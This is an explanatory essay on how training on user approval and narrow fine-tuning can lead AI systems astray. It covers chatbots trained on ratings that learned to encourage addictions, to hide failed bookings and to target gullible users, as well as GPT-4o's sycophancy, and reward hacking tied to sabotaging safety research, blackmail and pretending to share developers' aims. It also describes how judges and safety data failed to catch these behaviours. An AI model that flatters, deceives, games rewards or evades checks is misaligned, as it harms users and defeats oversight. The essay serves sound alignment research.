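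Experiments on individuals can miss effects on the people who write the posts. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that these writers learn from the ranking which kinds of posts spread, and so gradually change what everyone can see. A participant whose own feed changes for a few weeks still reads posts by people who learned from the old ranking.

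### Whether training rewarded the change

So the choice of posts can shift opinions a little, at least on X, but this does not show that training favoured a ranking because it shifted opinions. X's algorithm increased engagement in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, but the posts it showed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The posts' popularity could explain the extra engagement even if nobody's opinions had changed. It is also unclear whether users with more conservative views engage more with the feed. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects may depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, which would be a human choice and not something the system learned.

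A feed can also earn reward without changing its users' tastes. Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, reports on an audit which found that X promotes posts at odds with users' stated values. The researchers suggest that this may happen because people reply to posts they dislike. If so, the feed is rewarded for those replies and doesn't need to change users' values.

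Someone's feed may change even if their tastes have not. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) examines what happens after a temporary campaign shows people more of one kind of content. A system that has rarely shown someone gardening videos has little evidence about whether they like them. The system learns this from the campaign, so the feed stays different afterwards. The person may have liked gardening all along, even though the change looks like a new taste.

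The experiment by Stray and colleagues gives another reason for doubt. They used a browser extension to re-rank people's feeds, which reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes. If outsiders could increase time spent on X this way, X's own ranking was not close to the best possible one for holding users' attention. If X's system had not found these gains, it may well not have found more elaborate strategies for reshaping its users either.

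Kasirzadeh and Evans's second definition suggests a better test. A platform could train two versions of its ranking system on the same data, one with credit for later engagement and one without, and compare their users' opinions and tastes after several months. A larger change under the first version would be evidence that training had rewarded the change. The field experiments above compare feeds, but none varies the training this way. Outsiders would need the platform's permission to run this test, and companies rarely give it when the results might embarrass them.

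### A newsfeed rewarded for seeming unbiased

Stuart Armstrong helped write a thought experiment about a feed whose makers are trying to be fair, in reply to an argument about deception. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested that an AI system might cooperate while it was weak and pursue its own values once nobody could stop it. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected that faking human values is harder than having them, so a system that tried to deceive people would at first do it badly, and they would catch it.

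In the example, a company accused of slanting its newsfeed promises to show only unbiased stories. Readers can label each story as biased or unbiased, and the company trains the feed to get as many "unbiased" labels as possible. But readers have biases, so the feed learns to pick stories that *seem* unbiased to each of them. A story that agrees with a reader's opinions may get more "unbiased" labels than a fair one. The feed misleads people from its first successful update, and this doesn't require it to have a concept of bias.

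If the feed is rewarded for a whole month of labels, it can also increase its reward by changing readers. Suppose a reader labels 60% of stories as unbiased, but 85% for a while after seeing a blatantly slanted one, because other stories look fair in comparison. Twenty-one ordinary stories would get 12.6 "unbiased" labels on average, while one blatantly slanted story followed by twenty ordinary ones would get 17. With many users, a feed could discover this effect by chance on a few suggestible readers and then learn which slanted stories produce it in other kinds of people.

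The system gets better at misleading readers by the same process that improves its score, without ever deciding to lie, so there may be no clumsy first lie for anyone to catch. This only partly answers Goertzel, because overseers can look for effects on people as well as for lies. One commenter suggested testing the feed on simulated readers, where its makers could see any manipulation. A blatantly slanted story in every batch would also be easy to spot in the company's records.

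Another commenter objected that the programmers had in effect asked for this. The commenter argued that organisations offering "unbiased" news usually have a bias to spread, so the feed is manipulative because its owners want it to be, as long as the manipulation isn't too obvious. The reply was that motives make no difference, because a company that sincerely wanted fair news would get the same result from the same training, and that anyone who says the programmers asked for it should be able to name a procedure they ought to have used instead.

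A separate comment raised the possibility of training a classifier on a fixed set of articles already labelled as biased or unbiased, just as other classifiers are trained to tell cats from dogs. Training would not reward such a classifier for influencing readers, just as it would not reward a calculator trained on a fixed list of sums. A commenter who replied doubted that it would work, since bias is a far more complicated concept than a cat. There is less reason for that doubt now that language models can judge text. Stray and colleagues used such models to pick out posts that both Republicans and Democrats would value. A newsfeed could rank stories by a similar rating of bias, and changing its readers would not raise its score unless the company went back to training on readers' labels. The classifier's own biases would still shape what everyone read.

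## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

A newsfeed trained on readers' "unbiased" labels is scored on their opinions rather than on any measure of fairness. Many chatbots are trained partly in the same way. Users click thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply, and the company trains the model to get more thumbs up. A user's reaction directly sets the score in this kind of training, whereas in the calculator it could affect the score only by changing which sums the network received later.

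All four conditions can hold at once for a chatbot trained on its users' approval. The score rises if people become easier to please (payoff), and people read the reply before they rate it (channel). Training attributes the rating to the reply (feedback), and a language model can write flattery or lies as easily as explanations (reach). Myopic training doesn't help much, because the reply affects the user before the user rates it.

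### How a rating changes the model

Researchers call the standard method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It usually goes like this:

1. The company trains a language model on a large amount of text, then on examples of good replies.
2. People react to the model's replies. Paid annotators often compare two replies to the same question, while users click a thumb.
3. The company trains a second network, the *reward model*, to predict these reactions, because asking a person about every reply would be too slow and expensive.
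4. The language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely.

Suppose a rating R depends on the quality q of the reply and on the rater's state of mind s, meaning what the rater believes and feels. With dashes for slopes as before, the slope of the expected rating is

R_q × q′ + R_s × s′,

where R_q and R_s measure how strongly the rating responds to quality and to state of mind. The first term rewards better replies. The second rewards replies that leave the rater in a more generous mood or a more convenient belief. On a fixed list of sums, the term for influencing users was zero because the list couldn't change. Here s′ is rarely zero, since almost any useful reply changes what the reader thinks.

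A reply can also earn a better rating without changing the user, either by telling them what they already wanted to hear or by exploiting a mistake in the reward model. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a model trained to get more "love" reactions started to say "bye!" to users who weren't leaving. Users tend to give that reaction at the end of a conversation, so the reward model had learned to associate farewells with "love" reactions.

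*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which covers chatbots in a live product, reports similar problems with a network that predicted whether users would give a reply a thumbs up. Users often gave no thumbs up to an early clarifying question but gave one to the final answer, so the network favoured long answers over questions. They also tended to give one at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common, so the network favoured flattery. *CharacterFlywheel* stopped training directly on these predictions and used them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies.

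### An experiment with simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied what a chatbot would do to get a good rating. Language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10, and the researchers prompted many of these simulated users to reward harmful replies.

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already gone through safety training. In each round, it held a new batch of conversations, and the researchers adjusted its weights using the best-rated sixteenth as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones. They then repeated the process with the updated model. They did this in four settings, with about 128,000 different opening situations in total.

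| Setting | What the model learned to do | Average rating before | Average rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user tells a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, such as gambling or drug use | Encourage the urge | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| A user wants to book a trip, table or ticket, but the booking tool fails | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| A user is unsure whether to do something risky | Play down the risks so that the user goes ahead | 8.35 | 9.50 |
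| A user asks a political question that hints at their own views | Agree strongly, however extreme the view | 6.76 | 9.62 |

In one conversation, the trained model told a transplant patient that missing a single dose of medication probably wouldn't make much difference. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion weights.

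The training accounted for only the next one or two replies, so manipulation in this case needed almost no foresight. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten replies, harmful behaviour did not increase significantly, which they put down to unstable training.

### Finding the few users who can be manipulated

Most people would not approve of a therapist who encouraged their addiction, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population in which only some users rewarded harmful advice. They called these users *gameable*. The model received notes that described gameable users as easily led and the others as independent.

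Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else sensible advice. Its average ratings show why it had to tell them apart:

| Model | Rating from gameable users | Rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 |
| Trained with gameable users only | 8.61 | 1.42 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.50 | 7.14 |

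In a population with 2% gameable users, the model that encouraged everyone would average 0.02 × 8.61 + 0.98 × 1.42, or about 1.6. The model that distinguished between users would average about 7.1. Raising the rating from gameable users from 4.30 to 6.50 adds only 0.02 × 2.20 = 0.044 points to the overall average, so a company that watched the average would not notice. The model learned the behaviour anyway because it was trained on individual conversations, and harmful replies got much better ratings in those with gameable users.

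The model could learn whom to target even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In follow-up experiments with half the users gameable, Williams and colleagues made gameable users like red and the others like blue, and the model learned to target the users who liked red even faster. They suspect that the word "gullible" had made the model more careful at first. Without notes, and with similar or identical opening messages, the model could still use the user's second message. It then behaved harmfully in about 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others, so some of the others got harmful advice by mistake.

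A paid annotator is harder to target in this way, because the model usually has no information about who will rate its reply. It can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

### Safeguards that failed or backfired

One safeguard, mixing ordinary safety training into every round, barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so the model looked safer than it was. These tests were generally poor at detecting the problem. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original.

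Williams and colleagues also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried worked reliably. In the therapy and political settings, GPT-4o-mini removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

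The booking assistant is the clearest case of a safeguard that backfired. With the judge in place, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to discourage users from booking. When a user who wanted a film festival pass mentioned a worry about subtitles, the model agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a short film first. It never mentioned that the booking system was down. The judge had access to the error message and instructions to treat hiding errors as deception, but it often let these replies through.

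This closely resembles a calculator that discourages users from entering hard sums. The model couldn't complete the task, so it earned a better score by changing what the user wanted.

Williams and colleagues also had some models write out private reasoning before each reply, using a prompt that repeatedly pressed them about their motives. The models nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, though in rare cases they described keeping control over the user as the aim. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, so it's weak evidence of intent.

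The experiment's setup favored manipulation in some ways, since the booking tool failed every time and users who took the risky action always enjoyed it. The results show that a chatbot trained on user feedback will learn to identify and target people who reward manipulation, if there are any. The experiment can't show how many real users are like that. Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. That fits their results, but it doesn't establish that the training caused the chatbots' behavior.

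### Human evaluators who accepted wrong answers

Ratings can reward answers that merely look correct, as well as answers that tell people what they want to hear. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They recruited 35 experienced readers to judge answers about long stories and 10 programming students to judge code. The readers had three minutes per answer. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

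The question-answering model was trained with two reward models, one based on ratings of similar answers and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The programming model received its reward for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, to imitate how the students checked code.

| Task | Rise in answers that people approved, in percentage points | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
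|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the accuracy of the answers, but the question-answering model became better at inventing or selecting quotations and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied more on their own simple tests, which the code often passed. In one case, its program passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the student's first test.

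These results have not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the question-answering model received only a short piece of each story. In about 86 to 88% of cases, that piece didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could score an argument on whether it sounded good but not on whether it was true.

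Chandna and colleagues repeated the version based on general preferences with the full stories, a newer model and some other fixes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell, disappeared. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern didn't return. So the missing text explains why the model failed to learn the right answers, but it may not fully explain the original result. They tested only one of the three set-ups and had no human evaluators.

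People in the original study accepted more wrong answers, so persuasive errors are a real possibility. But the study is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces them, because a model that can't find the right answer, and whose judge can't recognise it, can improve only by becoming more persuasive.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in a real product that was trained on feedback from its users.

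### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reports that the chatbot praised its users excessively, even those who said they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *Sycophancy* is the usual term for this tendency to please users at the expense of truth or good advice.

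OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

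As an invented example, suppose honest criticism earns 0.7 from the main signal and 0.5 from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while flattery earns 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings carry a share w of the total weight, criticism earns 0.2 × (1 − w) − 0.4 × w = 0.2 − 0.6w more than flattery. Flattery therefore earns more once w exceeds one third, even though the main signal hasn't changed and, at that point, still carries most of the weight.

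The automated tests before release looked good, partly because none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. This was predictable in hindsight, because an A/B test that counts approval is an outer loop with the same bias as the training. It can't show that a model has become too eager for approval. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

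The release started on Thursday 24 April and was complete the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

This is the best real example of approval training going wrong, but it isn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. The company has not published a comparison with a version of the update trained without users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

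In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would penalise flattery that people come to regret. But if the company still measures satisfaction by what users say or do, training would also reward a model for changing users over a longer period, as with feeds trained for long-run engagement.

### Flattery in the models of 2026

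Sycophancy is still common. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites research finding that AI systems endorse people's actions more often than other people do, even when the actions are unsafe or unethical.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) measured sycophancy in an experiment where 1,500 people made decisions about topics such as investments, public policy and sharing money. Each person said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found about the same level of sycophancy on average, with no upward trend over time.

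People who leaned in opposite directions still ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chatbot, apparently because the chatbot also gave them useful information. A version instructed to be more sycophantic brought them together less. People also found it less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less willing to use it again.

This suggests that flattery raises ratings only up to a point. If users in general dislike heavier flattery, training on their ratings should not produce it. But that point is an average across users, and a model that can recognise the people who want more flattery may flatter them more, as the experiment with 2% gameable users showed.

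Approval training may also be less to blame for everyday flattery than researchers used to think. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. In one test, whenever a model correctly answered a maths or medical question, a simulated user objected with increasingly forceful arguments, and the researchers counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

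| Model | After pretraining | After learning from example replies | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

Preference training, which teaches a model to favour replies that raters preferred, made only OLMo 3 more likely to give in. Across this and two other tests, one on opinions and one on personal advice, it increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after an earlier stage, in which the models learned from example replies. Yang and colleagues also found that the most sycophantic training datasets all came from that stage.

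This doesn't contradict OpenAI's account, because the open models learned from prepared datasets of better and worse replies, while GPT-4o's new signal came from its own users. But it does mean that a chatbot that flatters may have learned to do so from the text it imitated rather than from ratings.

### A maths tutor rated by thumbs up

Suppose the calculator company replaces its network, which outputs only numbers, with a tutor that explains its answers, and trains the tutor on students' ratings. Students give a thumbs up to 80% of correct answers and 80% of wrong answers that they don't recognise as wrong, but to only 10% of answers that they recognise as wrong. When the tutor says that it isn't sure, they give it a thumbs up 40% of the time.

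In the lying calculator experiments, only 15% of students showed suspicion of a badly wrong long division answer. If the tutor's students notice errors at that rate, a wrong answer gets a thumbs up with probability 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.695. If a more persuasive explanation cuts the rate to 5%, the probability of a thumbs up rises to 0.765.

| Reply to a hard problem | Average score from thumbs up | Score from a program that checks the answer |
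|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.80 | 1 |
| Wrong answer, persuasive explanation | 0.765 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, plain explanation | 0.695 | 0 |
| "I'm not sure" | 0.40 | 0 |

The tutor gets much more approval by bluffing than by admitting uncertainty. The ratings reward correct answers, but learning to solve the problem adds only 0.105 points, compared with 0.07 for learning to explain the wrong answer well. Once the tutor has learned to be persuasive, getting the problem right adds only 0.035. Training on approval therefore rewards the tutor for misleading students and removes most of its incentive to get better at maths.

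Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would also reward giving in to a student who insists on a wrong answer, if students prefer agreement. The open models that Yang and colleagues tested already do this often.

A network that outputs only a number has far fewer ways to mislead users than a chatbot has. It can't flatter them or invent a justification, but training on their ratings would still reward errors that look plausible. Students were less likely to suspect the lying calculator's small errors than its large ones.

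### What a checking program removes

With a checking program, the tutor's score depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The effect on the four conditions depends on which kind of influence is at issue:

| Condition | Pleasing or misleading the student | Steering the student towards easier problems |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff | Removed, because the student's opinion no longer counts | Remains, because easier problems still raise the share of correct answers |
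| Channel | Remains | Remains |
| Feedback | Removed, because training never sees the student's reaction | Removed if training credits each answer only with its own score |
| Reach | Remains | Remains |

The checker therefore addresses the problem that approval creates, but not the calculator's original problem. If the company used reinforcement learning over a student's whole history, or compared tutors by monthly accuracy, the tutor could still score better by discouraging students from asking hard problems.

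Wen and colleagues tried something similar when they trained their models again with a reward only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test. Accuracy improved, and wrong answers became much less misleading than after the original training. The programming part of their study also shows that the quality of the checker matters a great deal. Both reward systems were automatic, but one ran two easy tests per problem and the other about 34. With only the two easy tests, the model learned to write programs that looked correct.

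Explanations are harder to check than sums, which have one right answer that a conventional calculator can find. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct answers to questions about stories, its explanations were generally unconvincing, because nothing in training rewarded good ones. A company that wanted a better teacher would be tempted to bring back students' ratings for the explanations, which would also bring back the incentive to please students.

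Training with a checker doesn't remove habits that a model already has either. The last stage of training for OLMo 3 rewarded answers that a program could verify. Afterwards, the model abandoned correct answers slightly more often when challenged, and agreed with users' stated opinions 93.5% of the time, up from 81.8%. The checker scored the model's answers to problems, not how it responded to someone who disagreed.

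### Why ratings have not taught models to threaten

The models in these studies learned to flatter, lie about bookings, hide risks and defend wrong answers, but none of the studies reports a model that learned to threaten the person rating it. In the closest case, a simulated restaurant owner asked Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot for help with his anger, and it told him to shout at his staff and family more so that they would fear him. This advice encourages him to coerce other people but puts no pressure on him.

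Threats are a poor strategy for a chatbot trained on ratings, because a user who feels threatened has an obvious reason to click thumbs down and loses nothing by doing so. A chatbot tutor might do better with milder pressure, such as telling students that it can only keep helping those who rate it well. Some students would probably comply, particularly before an exam.

Threats or pressure of this kind are also unlikely to come up in training, because a model with safety training encourages or agrees with people far more often than it threatens them. Flattery also raises ratings straight away, so training is less likely to go beyond it. AI agents have pressured people in order to finish a task, but they could work out that pressure would help without learning it from ratings.

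## A calculator built on a language model: how narrow training changes behaviour elsewhere

A company that wants its calculator to explain its answers would probably start with a pretrained language model rather than train a new network from scratch. It would then *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as sums with worked solutions. The pretrained model has already learned from human text how people flatter, bluff, bargain and threaten.

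Training is much more likely to produce coercion if it starts from a pretrained language model, because the model may already make threats occasionally and training would only have to make them more frequent. A network trained only on sums would need about 143 doublings of the odds to make one particular 30-character threat likely. If a pretrained model responds to a hard sum with some kind of threat once in a million times, twenty doublings would make a threat as likely as not.

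In the earlier cases, training favoured an influence on users only if that influence raised the score. But fine-tuning a language model on one narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated questions, even though the score never rewarded the change. This can also raise the odds of coercion, since bad behaviour can arise this way without raising the score or depending on feedback.

### Insecure code and bare numbers

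In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave harmful answers to 20% of their test questions, which were unrelated to code. In some answers it recommended crimes, and in others it claimed that AI should rule over humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*, where "misaligned" means roughly that a model acts against what its developers and users want.

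They compared this model with three others. One had learned from secure code, and one had learned to comply with harmful requests. The third had learned from the same insecure code, but in its examples the user had asked for flawed code, for instance to teach a class. None showed similar misalignment, so the insecure code alone can't explain it. Betley and colleagues suggest that it depends on the intent the examples imply.

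The effect was almost absent in weaker models and rose to about 50% in GPT-4.1. It also appeared in a model with no safety training, so it is not a by-product of that training.

A second dataset is closer to what a calculator would be trained on. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be evil and misaligned, had it continue lists of numbers, and then deleted the instruction from the data. The resulting 14,927 sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Models fine-tuned on them gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, most often when the question had the same format as the training examples. Control models, trained on numbers that GPT-4o produced with no special instruction or as a helpful assistant, showed no or almost no misalignment.

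So a dataset containing only numbers can affect how a model treats people. But a calculator company has no reason to collect numbers from a model told to be evil, and the company's data is more like the data in the control experiments.

### Wrong answers, including wrong sums

A company could more easily end up with wrong answers in its training data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, tested the effect of training on wrong answers in eight subjects, including maths, health and car maintenance. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, a subtly wrong one and an obviously wrong one. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer and asked them 44 unrelated questions. They counted a reply as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people,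 or promoted something illegal or unethical. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and no set of correct answers did.

The wrong answers came from a model instructed to give them, so they might have carried other traits of that model along with the errors. Wang and colleagues therefore also used reinforcement learning, where the only training signal is a reward. They trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that gave higher rewards to inaccurate answers on health, law, cars or code. Misalignment appeared again, so it does not depend on copying another model's text.

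*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) looks at how the effect varies with the size of the error. The researchers sorted wrong solutions to school maths problems into five levels. One problem asks for 90% of half of 240, which is 108. A solution at the mildest level sets up the sum correctly but gives 110. One at the middle level triples 240 instead of halving it, then makes a later slip and arrives at 324. One at the worst level takes 10% of 480 and gets 240.

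The model, Qwen3.6-27B, gave misaligned answers to 4% of unrelated questions after training on the mildest level and to more than 60% after training on the worst. It lost little general ability, so the misaligned answers were not just a result of damage to the model. The pattern was the same for trivia, cooking and sports rules.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between what the model writes and what it represents as true. After training, the model wrote wrong answers but still gave the correct one the highest probability when offered several to choose from. They tested this explanation on 12 single facts, such as the result of a referendum. One dataset made the model assert the false version. Another presented the same falsehood as part of a coherent alternative world, which the model came to represent more deeply as true. The second dataset caused less misalignment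 for 11 of the 12 facts.

The two studies' results differ on whether training on subtle or obvious errors causes more misalignment. Wang and colleagues found slightly more after subtle errors. This may be partly because they set aside absurd replies as incoherent when scoring, and models trained on obvious errors gave more of those replies.

### Cheating on coding tasks

A model can also learn bad behaviour that nobody put into the data. *Reward hacking* means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, for example by making a program stop before the tests run. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave models information about possible cheats, then trained them by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training.

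According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat on the coding tasks also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims. Models whose prompts included a statement that cheating was acceptable during training cheated just as readily but did not become broadly misaligned.

Jose and Stastny found the same pattern with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests that an honest solution would fail. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time, and their misalignment had risen along with the cheating. Misalignment stayed low in models trained with permission to cheat and in models trained on a version of the tasks without the loopholes.

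One of their tests, which comes close to the calculator question, gives the model a chance to use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a monitoring system. The test counts any misaligned reasoning or email, so its score doesn't show how often the model used blackmail.

The effect is less reliable in other models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, repeated Anthropic's study with four open models. The models often learned to cheat, but they did not consistently become more misaligned. When the prompt described the cheats, the highest average misalignment in the paper's table of the worst runs was 6.4%. In one run, a 7-billion-weight model that had instead learned about the cheats from documents framed a colleague for misconduct in 65% of trials. In a setting that combined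 both methods, the largest model became less misaligned.

Wang and colleagues also tested a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on about 80% of its coding tasks. It scored 0% on their main measure of misalignment, but it was more likely than a version trained with a stricter grader to pretend that it had used tools it didn't have and to remove safety checks.

### Why permission reduces the spread

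Researchers call the permission statement an *inoculation prompt*. It may work because it leaves the model less to learn. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) sketches this idea mathematically. Suppose a model at first cheats on 5% of tasks without permission and on 80% with it, and training raises the rate to 100%. The rate has to rise by 95 percentage points if the training prompts lack the permission statement, but by only 20 if they include it. If half of that 20-point rise carries over to prompts without permission, cheating on them goes from 5% to 15%.

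This explains why the cheating mostly stays within the permitted setting. The kind of character that would produce the training examples helps explain why other bad behaviour doesn't follow. The table assumes that the model can write as an honest helper or as a rule-breaker, and that the rule-breaker starts with a 1% share. It applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, to a single training example. All the percentages are invented.

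| Training example | Chance that the honest helper does this | Chance that the rule-breaker does this | New share of the rule-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats against instructions | 0.1% | 50% | 83% |
| Cheats with permission | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| Gives a correct answer | 98% | 50% | 0.5% |

Gradient descent strengthens whatever makes the training examples more probable, without calculating these shares. A rule-breaking character makes forbidden cheating much more probable, but it also has other habits, such as lying. Permitted cheating fits a rule-following character equally well, so training on it does not favour the rule-breaker.

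One drawback of permission is that a model may learn to show the unwanted behaviour whenever a similar prompt appears, as Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) note in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports this effect with a related method. Every cue that resembled the training prompt raised misalignment, and even a prompt that negated the original often did so.

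Golechha and colleagues measured no benefit from permission to cheat in their own models. In discussing the results, Golechha, Black and Bloom agreed with a reader that the low rates of misalignment and wide error bars made it hard to draw a conclusion. Closing the loophole is the better remedy for a calculator company, because the model then can't learn to cheat by using it.

### Competing explanations

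The idea of a rule-breaking character is a simple version of the *persona* explanation. On this explanation, a model learns in pretraining to write like many different kinds of people, and narrow training on bad answers strengthens the unpleasant ones. Wang and colleagues looked for such personas with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. Among its 2.1 million features, they found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective was active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it in misaligned models made them less so.

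This is good evidence of a causal role because the intervention works in both directions. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) got similar results with four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Increasing a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text that activates these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

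Another explanation is that training finds a general change towards bad behaviour more easily than a narrow one. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, found that the general change is more stable and efficient than one limited to the training task. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, the same researchers trained models to give bad medical advice but behave normally elsewhere. To do this, they had to penalise any change in the models' behaviour on other subjects.

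Earlier work by Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different bad datasets shift in nearly the same internal direction. But *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that a shared direction does not show whether the same parts of each network produce the behaviour.

A third explanation is that people who write about cheating often link it with other wrongdoing, so a model that learns to cheat may move towards other wrongdoing too. Jose and Stastny tried to break this link by training a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models not trained on the documents.

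Jose and Stastny had more success creating a new link. Their documents associating reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences made cheating models judge actions that way more often. The researchers conclude that new documents can add an association but may not be able to override one from pretraining. They tested only one model, and the pretraining data were vastly larger than their set of documents.

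These explanations fit together fairly well. Correlations in text could create a persona, the persona could correspond to a direction inside the network, and that direction could be easy for training to follow. Two other findings support the idea that pretraining plays a part. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant internal structure before any narrow training and compared it with random controls. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before narrow training to partly predict how it would answer test questions afterwards.

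The conflict that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues describe is harder to fit into this account. When they measured the training data for persona traits such as dishonesty, their two false versions of each fact scored about equally badly, yet one caused more misalignment. This suggests that such measurements miss something, although the researchers measured only eight traits, which they had chosen in advance.

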